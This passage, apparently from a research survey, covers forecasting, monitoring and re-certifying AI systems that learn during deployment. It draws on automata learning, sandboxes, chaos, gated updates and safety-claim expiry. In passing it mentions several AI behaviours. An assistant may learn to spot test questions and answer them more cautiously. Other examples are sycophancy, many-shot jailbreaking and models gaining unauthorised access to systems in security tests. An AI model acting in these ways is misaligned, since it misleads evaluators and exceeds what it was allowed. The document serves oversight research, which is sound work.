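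Ferreira, Henry and colleagues proved that, for changing systems, the store always contains exactly the observations that no later observation contradicts, and that the learning algorithm restarts exactly when a contradiction appears. They left experiments on changing systems to future work. Their noise experiments are a poor substitute, because in those they selected the machine that the algorithm had proposed most often, whereas they recommend the most recent machine for a system that changes.

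When a new observation contradicts the model, the right repair depends on whether the observation is noise or the system has changed. If an assistant refuses a question nine times and then answers it, an observer who suspects noise should keep the refusal in the model, while one who suspects a change should replace it with the answer. Both explanations are usually possible with an AI system, and only repeating the question can show which is right.

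An observer can also look for behaviour in ordinary use that contradicts the model. Bertolino, Calabrò and colleagues proposed this in 2012 as "never-stop learning", part of a European project to connect incompatible networked systems. A monitor follows real interactions and tries to trace them through the current model. If no state in the model is consistent with an interaction, the software turns it into a counterexample and resumes active learning. They were still implementing the approach when they described it, so their article contains no results.

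This kind of monitoring needs no test requests until something goes wrong, and it concentrates on behaviour that users encounter. But it can miss a change for a long time. In the pharmacy example, the monitor would detect the change only when someone who had claimed twice to be a nurse received an answer, sent another message, and got a reply that differed from the old one.

A simple addition is to give each part of the model an expiry date, so that the observer removes transitions it has not seen recently. This removes obsolete behaviour, but also rare behaviour that is still possible, such as a response to an emergency.

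### Measuring a service again after an update

For a system that sorts inputs into categories, the counterpart of a state machine is a confusion matrix. Each cell gives the share of inputs that have a given true label and receive a given label from the system. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *How Did the Model Change?*, measured how these matrices changed in commercial services that recognise speech, facial emotions and sentiment in text. Between spring 2020 and spring 2021, accuracy on the same data changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset.

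*Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, shows why overall accuracy is not enough. IBM's speech service became 7 points less accurate on one set of spoken digits, largely because it now often transcribed "four" as "five". Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on a set of reviews, but this change combined a 2.7-point gain from negative reviews with a 0.6-point loss from positive ones.

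To measure a new matrix cheaply, their method, MASA, divides the inputs into groups by true label and difficulty. It sends more requests from the groups in which the service's labels vary most. For a group that makes up a share p of the inputs, the ideal number of requests is proportional to p × σ, where:

σ² = 1 − sum of the squared shares of each label the service gives

If the service gives every input in a group the same label, σ is zero and a few requests are enough. MASA starts without a value for σ, so it first sends two requests from each group and updates its estimates as replies arrive. It also prioritises groups with few requests so far, because their first replies may have been unrepresentative.

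The same rule works for refusals. Suppose the original pharmacy assistant now refuses 35% of dose questions, which make up a fifth of requests, and 1.25% of other requests. The observer should send about 520 dose questions in every 1,000 requests, instead of the usual 200. This gives the same accuracy with about 39% fewer requests.

In the 12 cases where accuracy had changed, MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer requests than uniform sampling to estimate the change to the same precision. For IBM's service on the spoken digits, the number fell from 18,500 to 2,400. Chen, Cai and colleagues derived these numbers from upper limits on the error, so the savings could be somewhat different if measured by actual error.

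MASA sends more requests where the service's labels vary, rather than where change is most likely. This makes sense for estimating the whole matrix. If a service began calling every "four" a "five", the change would be large, but a few requests would reveal it because the replies would all agree. MASA reduces the number of requests needed for a new measurement, but it still takes every new number from fresh requests and uses the old matrix only for comparison. It works only for classification, and the service must not change while the observer is sending the requests.

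### Systems that change while the observer is learning

Automata learning needs a way to return the system to the same starting state. Opening a new account does this for an assistant that remembers its users, but the observer then learns only how the assistant responds to new users, not to those with months of history. If the weights change with use, an outside observer cannot reset the system.

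The methods described here also rely on repeatable answers. An observer could get these from an AI model by sorting its replies into "refuse" and "answer", sending each conversation several times and recording the majority, but this would miss some changes in behaviour. If the refusal rate for a question fell from 70% to 55%, the learned machine would not change, because most replies would still be refusals.

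The number of states is another obstacle. The machine in the conflict-aware experiments has 66 states, far fewer than an assistant that stores notes in ordinary language. The observer can keep the machine small by tracking only a few types of message and reply, but the assistant's replies may then seem inconsistent because they can depend on details the observer has ignored.

Finally, each version has to last long enough for the observer to learn it. Cursor's fastest releases of Composer are about five hours apart. An observer sending one input a second would need 35 days to learn a machine that takes three million inputs, and Cursor could release more than 160 versions in that time. Even if repair took a hundredth as many inputs, it would last over eight hours. The observer could get around this by running many conversations at once, since Composer's weights stay fixed between releases.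 This would not work for an assistant that learned from every conversation, because the extra conversations would also make it change faster.

If the system changes during the work, the resulting model may not describe any version that ever existed. Suppose the pharmacy observer had also recorded CCCDD before the change, when it ended in two answers. After the change, the observer repeats CCDD and gets an answer followed by a refusal. The two sequences differ from the third message on, so the records do not contradict each other, and a rule that keeps the newest reply will leave both in the store. The learning algorithm then has to produce a model in which two claims get a user one answer and three get at least two, which is not how the assistant behaved before or after the change.

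Repeating CCCDD would correct the mistake. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues let the observer reserve a share of tests for rechecking the oldest records. In their noise experiments, the size of that share made no significant difference, but it would probably matter more for a changing system. If the system keeps changing faster than the observer can recheck, some records will always be out of date. The observer may then do better with a coarser model, such as a refusal rate for each type of request, which takes hundreds of requests to refresh instead of millions.

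## Can an observer predict how a system will learn?

Re-estimating the model, raising alarms and repairing old records all respond to a learning system only after its behaviour has changed. An observer who knew the system's update rule could calculate the changes before they happened.

Suppose a new pharmacy assistant refuses 98% of dangerous dose questions when it goes into service. At each interaction, learning closes 0.1% of the gap between its refusal rate r and 60%:

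r(n+1) = r(n) + 0.001 × (0.60 − r(n))

After n interactions, the refusal rate is 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.999^n. It falls by 0.038 percentage points at the first interaction and by a little less each time after that. Other update rules start with the same slope but lead to different refusal rates.

| Update rule | After 200 interactions | After 1,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 0.1% of the gap to 60% | 91.1% | 74.0% | 60% |
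| Closes 0.2% of the gap to 79% | 91.7% | 81.6% | 79% |
| Falls by 0.038 points every time | 90.4% | 60.0% | 0% |

If the observer pauses learning after 200 interactions and runs 200 tests, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. The three rules differ by at most 1.3 points at that stage, so the observer can't tell them apart. Distinguishing the first rule from the straight line would take about 13,000 tests. After 500 interactions it would take only about 740, but by then the refusal rate would be down to 83% or 79%.

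Early tests mainly measure the product of how fast the assistant learns and how far it has left to go. Closing 0.1% of a 38-point gap and closing 0.2% of a 19-point gap both produce a change of 0.038 points. To choose between these possibilities, the observer needs outside information, such as how the assistant's memory works or what happened to older copies.

### Conditioning in animals

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an update rule of the same form. It describes how an animal comes to expect an event such as food after a cue such as a light. Each cue has an associative strength V, which changes on every trial:

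change in V = k × (maximum − total V of all cues present)

The part in brackets is how much the food surprises the animal. The learning speed k depends on the food and on how noticeable the cue is.

Suppose k is 0.2 and the maximum is 1. After an animal has had 20 trials in which food follows a light, the light's strength is 0.99. If a tone then accompanies the light for another 20 trials, there is almost no surprise left to learn from, and the tone's strength reaches only about 0.006. In a second animal that gets the light and tone together from the start, each reaches a strength of about 0.5. Real animals show this effect, which the psychologist Leon Kamin called blocking. An observer who only counted how often food followed the tone would expect both animals to respond equally to the tone.

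Most of the rule's successes are predictions of which of two groups will respond more strongly. It is less useful for predicting exact response rates.

The rule reduces an animal's whole history to the current value of V, and some of its predictions fail as a result. It predicts that an animal that learned to expect food after a light, then unlearned this, will relearn it at the same speed as an animal learning it for the first time. In experiments, the first animal usually learns faster. The unlearned response also tends to return partially after a rest, which the rule can't explain. Animals that have often met a cue without food are slower to learn about it later, even though V stayed at zero during those earlier encounters.

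In each case, two animals behave alike on a test but then learn differently, because their internal states differ in ways the test did not reveal. The same could happen with an assistant whose refusal rate has fallen and whose provider retrains it until it refuses as often as it used to. Its refusal rate might fall faster the second time, and an observer could not predict this by testing its present behaviour.

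### Evidence in a context window

For language models, the most accurate learning model of this sort covers learning within a conversation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats each example in the context window as evidence that the language model should behave in a certain way.

Their main experiments used the model Llama 3.1 8B and five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. For each persona there were 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions into the context, all with answers that fitted the persona, and measured the probability that the next answer would fit it too. They also varied the model's starting inclination by steering, which means adding a vector to its internal activity.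 Their formula is:

log odds of a matching answer = a·m + b + γN^c

m is the steering strength, b is the starting inclination, and N is the number of examples. The exponent c is below 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for a matching answer to become more likely than not, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured numbers. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results.

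However, Bigelow and colleagues held out other steering strengths, not later parts of a conversation. They predicted each curve after fitting the formula to full-length curves at other strengths. Forecasting the end of a conversation from its beginning is harder. Suppose an unsteered model gives the matching answer 0.7% of the time with no examples and 4.7% with ten. The formula can reproduce both numbers with c = 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, but these values put the crossing point at about 32, 46 or 100 examples respectively.

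The curve also rises steeply. With c = 0.6, the model in this example gives the matching answer 12% of the time after 20 examples and 95% of the time after 100. A safety test that stopped at 20 examples would miss most of the change. Attackers exploit this change in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the context with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. An observer who knew roughly what c was could at least work out how long the test had to be.

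The formula describes averages over many contexts better than single conversations, and it covers only behaviour that a model either shows or doesn't. Nobody has shown that it works for an assistant that writes its own notes over months.

### Opponents that learn

Players in a repeated game have a practical reason to model each other's learning. Experimental economists often describe it with experience-weighted attraction, in which a player keeps a score Q for each possible move. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, use this version:

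Q ← λQ + average payoff of the move against the opponent's current play

probability of a move = e^(βQ) / sum of e^(βQ) over all moves

The forgetting factor λ works as it does in exponential forgetting, and β determines how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

Suppose an opponent at rock–paper–scissors has scores of 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, and β is 1. The opponent will play rock 67% of the time, paper 24% and scissors 9%. Someone who knows this can play paper and gain an average of 0.58 points a round, if a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1.

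Galla and Farmer cite experiments in which the model reasonably approximated how people learn, but the best-fitting parameter values differed widely between games. For example, the weight that players give to payoffs they would have received from moves they did not make ranged from 0 to 0.94. An observer who has fitted the model to one game therefore can't assume that the same values apply to another.

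Using the forecast also changes what the opponent experiences. If one player keeps answering rock with paper, the other's score for rock falls. When both players learn, their models of each other can go badly wrong. In the simulations in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, two players could each cooperate or defect, and each fitted a small neural network to the other's moves. Both networks at first described tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, but as play went on they came to describe an opponent that defects. Similarly, when a provider forecasts an assistant's learning and intervenes, the assistant learns from the interventions.

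### Forecasting training runs

The largest test of forecasts of machine learning itself is from November 2026. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs. Forecasters saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest of the curve. The skill score compares the error with that of simply repeating the last value:

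skill = 1 − forecast error / error of repeating the last value

A perfect forecast scores 1. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on smooth curves of training loss, so its error was about a third of the simple forecast's. The best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13.

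One experiment shows that knowing the update rule can improve predictions. In a set of training runs, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves contained no sign of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time. Examples of related runs also helped, reducing the error in predicted loss curves by 39%.

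The result most relevant to safety is that no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Skill also dropped on sparsely recorded runs from the wider community, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31. The curves measured loss and reward, which usually change fairly regularly because training is designed to improve them. A refusal rate that changes as a side effect may be harder to forecast.

Some side effects are predictable, though. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier can predict which passages a model will reproduce word for word after fine-tuning. The classifier uses measurements of the model before fine-tuning and the results of one earlier run. It also worked on subjects, model families and model sizes it was not trained on.

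### Sandboxes and forecasting monitors

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a two-part plan for forecasting the behaviour of learning AI systems in general. The first part is a sandbox, a controlled setting in which many copies of a system each go through a long learning history. Evaluators write some of the histories, including hostile ones. In others, simulated users react to the system's replies, or the system chooses its own next task. The evaluators pause learning at regular intervals to test each copy.

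The second part is a forecasting monitor, a model trained on many examples from the sandbox. Each pause supplies one example, and the model learns to use the system's state at that time and the interactions that came next to predict the behaviour measured later. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the work on in-context evidence by Bigelow's team as an early example.

A provider might run 500 copies of the pharmacy assistant through 1,000 simulated conversations each, testing every copy after each hundred conversations. It would train the monitor on the histories of 400 copies and check its forecasts on the other 100. If the monitor gave some copies a 10% chance of their refusal rate falling below 80%, that should happen to about one in ten of them. The monitor should also report when a copy is becoming hard to forecast.

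This is still a proposal. Researchers have built versions of each part, but apparently nobody has combined them. The most developed sandbox is EvoPathBench (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Endpoint Performance*), built for agents that learn from simulated trading. It has 1,800 learning histories, each with five opportunities to learn. Before the first opportunity and after each of the five, the software freezes the agent's stored material and tests a read-only copy on tasks that never enter the learning history. Agents that do not learn go through the same tasks for comparison.

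In one type of history, an agent learned a skill and then worked on three unrelated tasks. With eight of the nine learning methods, the skill declined less on average than the non-learning agent's performance did. With the ninth, SkillOpt, it declined by 0.53 more on the benchmark's scale. Nearly all of this difference came from the worst tenth of outcomes, where it averaged 5.2. A monitor would have to predict which histories end up in that tenth, and a sandbox with few histories would give it very few examples to learn from.

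*AgentStream* (2026) and *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describe other test beds that run agents through a stream of tasks. Like EvoPathBench, they measure learning but do not predict it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to a monitor, setting the task of predicting from a training dataset whether fine-tuning on it will make a model misbehave. It compares four forecasters: a leading language model, the target model itself, a forecaster that is also given the results of training weaker models on the same data, and a model trained specifically for forecasting. A developer could use such forecasts to remove harmful data before training. However, the forecasts cover one planned round of training, whereas a learning assistant's future data depend partly on its own replies.

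*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an additional problem with asking models to forecast themselves. Training them to predict their own behaviour made their predictions better but also changed the behaviour. A Llama model changed most, and its predictions after the training partly described its earlier behaviour. A Gemma model hardly changed, and its predictions were nearly accurate after one round of training.

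*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate forecaster, which reads one piece of a model's reasoning and predicts, for example, how consistent the model's answers would be over repeated runs. This takes much less compute than running the model many times. But the model being forecast is frozen, so the forecaster would need new training data whenever learning changed the model.

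Other groups have made similar proposals. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) suggests watching an agent in use and, when it seems to drift, starting a mirrored copy in a sandbox to see how it handles unfamiliar situations. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post by researchers at the group Aether, lists sandboxes and monitors among projects that others could take up. The researchers had no immediate plans to build them, and had not thought enough about the obstacles to judge whether anyone could overcome them.

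### When small differences grow

A monitor can generalise from the sandbox to real use only if similar states and experiences lead to similar behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this condition may fail because of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially even though the system follows a fixed and fully known rule.

Chaos can occur in very simple learning. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who learn rock–paper–scissors by reinforcement and never forget anything. Each player's probability x of making a move changes according to:

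rate of change of x = x × (payoff of that move − player's average payoff)

A tie adds ε to one player's payoff and subtracts the same amount from the other's. The players' strategies follow regular, nearly repeating paths when ε is zero. Otherwise, some starting points lead to regular paths and others to chaotic ones.

The standard measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, h. A small initial difference grows roughly as e^(ht) over time t, so a positive h means chaos. In the simulations below, the first player began by playing rock half the time and paper 1% to 5% of the time. The second player's starting strategy was the same in every simulation. The table gives h multiplied by 1,000.

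| First player's initial share of paper | Ties pay 0 | Ties pay 0.25 | Ties pay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 16.6 | 28.1 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The values near 1 or below are numerical error around a true value of zero. With ties worth 0.25, a player who started out playing paper 3% of the time followed a chaotic path, while one who started at 4% followed a regular path. Sato and colleagues explain that regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

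At the highest value in the middle column, h = 0.049, a small difference doubles about every 14 time units in the model. If the observer's measurement of a strategy is off by one millionth, the error grows to 0.1 after about 235 units. Measuring the strategy a thousand times more precisely would extend this to about 376 units, only 60% longer.

Some quantities remain predictable even when learning is chaotic. In this game, a player's long-run average payoff is the same on every path, chaotic or regular. An observer could therefore forecast that average without being able to predict what the player would do in round 400. Likewise, a refusal rate averaged over many users might be predictable even when an individual assistant's behaviour isn't, but the observer would have to check this for each system.

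Nobody has yet shown how common chaos is in AI systems that learn in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that it is plausible, because these systems process text, manage memories and adjust weights in highly non-linear ways. A single pair of nearly identical copies that rapidly diverge would be evidence of chaos. Evaluators would first have to rule out ordinary randomness, because two identical assistants can give different replies to the same question and then learn from different conversations. Showing that chaos is absent is much harder, because sandbox tests may not reach the states where it occurs.

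### More than one settled behaviour

Stable learning can also be hard to forecast. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards and then stays in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. If a system has several attractors, histories from one basin contain no information about the others.

A classic example is the Hopfield network, whose units are either on or off and influence one another through fixed connections. The designer chooses the connections so that certain patterns are stable. If the network starts in a pattern similar to one of these, it settles into that one.

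In a small example, a network has five units, all with equal positive connections to one another. At each step, one unit takes the state of the majority of the other four, or keeps its own state if they are tied. If three units start on, the network ends with all five on. If two start on, it ends with all five off. A tester who tried every starting pattern with three or more units on, and no others, would see all five end on each time and might conclude that this was the only possible outcome.

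An agent with a memory could work in a similar way. A stored note about a successful refund makes another refund more likely, which produces another note. An agent that starts with a few stored refusals might become steadily stricter. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that stored material can reinforce itself like this, that long contexts can lock a model into one way of behaving, and that changing weights can settle into many different solutions. Users can strengthen an attractor, a behaviour the system tends to settle into, by rewarding that behaviour.

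Evaluators can show that a second attractor exists by finding one history that settles somewhere new, but they can't rule one out by testing any finite number of histories. They can only put an upper limit on how often histories lead to one. If they run 300 randomly chosen histories and none ends badly, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories would. Among a million users, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad outcomes. The limit also applies only to histories like the ones in the sandbox. An attacker will look for an unusual sequence of inputs that leads to the bad attractor, and the assistant may stay there after the attacker has left.

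### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that developers can choose update rules that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive rule, which makes two copies with different states more alike whenever they receive the same experiences. The first rule for the pharmacy assistant is contractive. If one copy starts with a refusal rate of 98% and another with 90%, the 8-point difference shrinks to 2.9 points after 1,000 interactions and 0.4 points after 3,000. Errors in the observer's initial measurement shrink in the same way, so chaos cannot occur, and a given stream of experience can lead to only one behaviour.

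But a contractive rule also makes the system forget. With this rule, an experience from 5,000 interactions ago has only 0.7% of its original influence. Forgetting that a customer is allergic to penicillin would be a serious fault. Safety training before release would also fade, unless the developer kept it outside the part that learns. And a predictable outcome can still be bad, since both copies in this example end up refusing only 60% of dangerous questions.

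Studies of learning in games support a weaker version of the idea. Galla and Farmer generated random games with 50 possible moves for each player. Learning tended to settle down when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss, and to be chaotic when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Some of the chaos involved so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would have let an observer forecast it. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports that even learners whose memories decay can cycle or behave chaotically.

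A second option is to limit how much experience a system accumulates before someone resets it or reviews what it has learned. This can work even when nobody knows the update rule. If the pharmacy cleared its assistant's notes every 200 interactions, the refusal rate would stay above 90% under all three rules in the first table.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers some support from fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code learned the task before they began to misbehave on unrelated questions, and stopping early preserved the skill while avoiding the misbehaviour. In such cases, a limit on how long a system learns would sacrifice little of the skill. But the note-keeping agents that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested became less safe early on and then levelled off. For agents like those, a limit short enough to prevent the decline might also remove most of the benefit of learning.

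The third option is a circuit-breaker, which pauses learning or restores an earlier snapshot when behaviour differs from the forecast. If the monitor predicts a refusal rate of 91% and the true rate is 80%, about 55 tests would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Restoring a full snapshot is safer than retraining the assistant until it behaves as before, because the snapshot restores the whole internal state, including anything that affects how fast the assistant learns.

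Rollback can't undo harm that happened before the alarm, and the same users may lead the assistant back to the same state. Rollback also depends on forecasts staying accurate for at least as long as it takes to test the assistant. In a chaotic system, forecasts might fail so often that the provider would always be rolling back. Still, rollback is probably the most useful of the three options at present, because nobody has to prove that chaos or a second attractor is absent.

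Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider what motivates a system to learn. Curiosity would take it to more varied states, which makes forecasting harder but may reveal attractors that a cautious system would never reach in the sandbox. A drive to avoid surprise would make forecasting easier but may leave those attractors undiscovered.

### Alternative views

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there may be no general-purpose learning system that avoids both chaos and multiple attractors, but they say only experiments can settle the question. The experiments are worth running, though this argument gives no reason to expect them to succeed. The conflict between contraction and lasting memory suggests that developers would have to give up some usefulness to build such a system.

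Another objection is that filters on a system's outputs already provide enough protection. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a learning system may acquire new abilities or tendencies that the filters miss or catch too late. The strength of this reply depends on the harm. A filter can block instructions for making a poison whatever the assistant has learned, so no forecast is needed. It is much less likely to detect that an assistant has gradually stopped asking customers about their other medicines, because each answer looks acceptable by itself.

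Developers may already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning models and attacking them before release. The sandbox has a similar aim but adds long sequences of ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to cause a failure. Testing every agent that users might build around a model is hard, which Pacchiardi and colleagues see as a further reason to study how such agents develop.

The last alternative is to test a system on all its tasks after every learning step, as researchers do in traditional online learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. It is more realistic for systems that learn centrally, such as Cursor's Composer. A provider that can run thorough tests at every step has little need for a forecast. Forecasting matters most when millions of copies learn separately, but a sandbox can also cover the smallest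 share of possible histories for these systems.

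## When must a safety claim be renewed, and what must the provider supply?

A provider's claim that its assistant fails on fewer than 8% of requests is based on tests from particular dates. If the assistant keeps learning, those results eventually stop supporting the claim, and someone has to decide when new tests are due. Outsiders can run some of these tests, but only the provider can freeze a version of the assistant, log what the assistant learned or give others access to its weights.

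### Evaluations with an expiry date

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, Fazl Barez argues that evaluations of a learning system expire, much as Chan argues that model cards do. If the weights change with use, a government institute's test report describes only the first of a long series of models.

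Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It talks to security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software flaws. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and answer them more cautiously. Nobody attacks the assistant in any of these scenarios. The second scenario, in which it learns to refuse less, has the most support so far. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after training on users' ratings, and the refund agent in the experiments by Shao, Ren and colleagues similarly learned to please customers.

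Barez's argument is too narrow because it covers only learning that changes the weights. Barez excludes stored memories because a provider can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. But agents with fixed weights have become less safe just by storing notes, and deleting a bad note does not always undo its effects. Evaluations of these agents also go out of date. The agents are already widely used, whereas Barez thinks frontier models are still some way from continual learning at scale.

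Barez suggests four measures. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it drifted too far. Providers would log what the model learned, and would build it so that the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while other parts learn. Certification would become continuous, with regulators monitoring the model's behaviour in real time. Barez acknowledges that none of these measures is fully developed.

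A drift limit is useful only if it measures behaviour. Limiting how far the weights can move would be easier to enforce, but *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it is a poor substitute. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 rounded values. Liu and colleagues let each weight change only within its rounding interval, so rounding the weights again reproduces the released file. In one series of six learning tasks, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, although every constrained weight still rounded to its original value.

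### Freezing and testing each update

In gated updating, users keep getting a fixed version while a copy learns. The provider then freezes the copy, tests it and releases it if it passes, as Cursor does with Composer. The system in use is then once again the one that was tested, but users have to wait to benefit from what the copy learned.

However, every new candidate is another chance for an unsafe version to pass by luck. If an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 will pass, and a 99% chance with 100. To keep the total at 5% however many updates there are, the provider can give update r a shrinking share of the permitted error:

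share for update r = 0.05 × 6/(π²r²)

The shares add up to 5% because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If the provider runs n tests, the chance that the measured failure rate is more than ε below the true one is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Setting this equal to the share gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1/share) / (2ε²)

The third column of the table uses ε = 0.02, so the true failure rate is at most 2 percentage points above the measured one. The last column gives the number of tests needed to show that the failure rate is below 2% when no test fails.

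| Update | Permitted error | Tests for a 2-point margin | Tests if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 33 | 4,400 | 173 |
| 10th | 1 in 3,290 | 10,100 | 401 |
| 100th | 1 in 329,000 | 15,900 | 629 |
| 1,750th | 1 in 101 million | 23,000 | 912 |

The number of tests per update grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the share, but the total still becomes large when updates are frequent. A provider that released a version every five hours would reach its 1,750th after a year and would have run about 36 million tests for the 2-point margin. One version a day would take about 6 million. The last column requires far fewer tests because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a failure rate near one half.

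Gating is far harder if every customer's copy learns separately. If a million copies each received one update, splitting the 5% equally among those updates would require about 21,000 tests per copy, or 21 billion in all. The provider would probably have to accept that some copies are bad and test a sample.

### A lifetime guarantee for AI analysts

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use the same shrinking shares for agents that analyse data. One of their agents decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. The researchers want to limit false approvals, where the agent declares the two drugs equivalent when they are not.

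Before each release, they freeze the new version and run it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is known to be "not equivalent". The simulations cover many scenarios, such as a study with 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out. The new version passes only if the upper confidence limit on its false-approval rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The chance of ever releasing a version above that rate is at most 0.5%. Any later decision in a simulated scenario then has a false-approval probability of at most:

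0.0452 + (1 − 0.0452) × 0.005 = 0.05

So the 5% here limits the error in each decision, whereas in the table above it was the chance of ever releasing a bad version.

The method reduces the number of tests needed by running a trusted reference analysis on the same simulated studies. If a first update's false-approval rate is one percentage point below the limit, and the reference's error limit needs none of the 0.5% allowance, the update would have a good chance of passing with about 23,500 simulated studies per scenario, by Sun and colleagues' formula. About 720 are enough if the reference's false-approval rate is also one percentage point below the limit and the update never approves a product that the reference rejects.

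In two experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates to an agent. One agent judged drug equivalence and the other decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Without validation, the false approval rate reached 9.8% and the false launch rate reached 18.3%. With validation, these rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them.

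Sun and colleagues also explain that a fixed benchmark is inadequate because, in an extreme case, a version could copy a valid analysis on every stored test and approve everything else. That version would pass the benchmark but have a false-approval rate of 100% on new data. The provider therefore needs fresh tests for every update.

The guarantee holds only if each version stays frozen between releases, the error limits for the reference analysis are correct, and real studies resemble one of the simulated scenarios. The last assumption is reasonable for drug trials, which follow standard designs, but much less so for conversations with the public, because nobody can simulate every kind of user. The experiments also took unusually few resources to run, because fixed software did the calculations and the validator could often skip the language model.

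One result supports Barez's idea of separating stable parts from learning ones. If an agent can follow only a fixed set of paths, each ending in a decision by fixed code, the provider can apply a stricter test that counts an approval if any path would lead to one. If the agent passes, the provider can replace its language model without new tests. The pharmacy assistant could similarly choose its dose answers from a fixed list. It could keep learning which answer to choose, and a safety claim would remain valid as long as even the worst answer on the list was acceptable.

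### Time, updates, drift and incidents

The simplest trigger for renewing a claim is elapsed time. Suppose a hospital accepts a failure rate of up to 8%, the provider has measured 5% with a margin of 2 points, and learning can raise the rate by at most 0.1 points a week. The claim then lasts:

(8 − 5 − 2) / 0.1 = 10 weeks

Running four times as many tests would halve the margin and extend the period to 20 weeks. But the maximum speed is an assumption, and the refund agent's sudden collapse shows how wrong that assumption can be. A fixed period therefore works better as an upper limit than as the only trigger for renewal.

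A known update is a good trigger for renewing a safety claim when updates are rare and the provider announces them. It is less useful for a system that changes after every conversation, because each change may seem too small to justify new tests. But a hundred updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points would raise it by 5 points in total.

If measured drift triggers renewal, the timing adjusts to the actual speed of learning. An observer can keep testing whether the failure rate has passed a stated tolerance, and renew the whole evaluation when it has. However, this trigger covers only the behaviour someone has chosen to measure. Regulators have started to consider drift monitoring. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses plans for detecting drift in the data that medical AI receives after release.

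An incident is the least desirable trigger for renewing a safety claim, because the harm comes first, but it can expose a false assumption that no drift test would examine. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began an internal analysis, planned an independent review by the evaluation group METR, and changed its containment and monitoring. This could happen without the models learning anything, because the mistaken claim was about their surroundings.

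These triggers work best together, with a claim expiring at whichever comes first.

### Living safety cases and evidence registers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In aviation or nuclear power, the argument largely stays the same until the next design change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner of an AI application may not control when its design changes, because another company can update the model inside it. The paper proposes software that revises the safety case after each test or design change, checks it for gaps and stores the approved versions in a registry.

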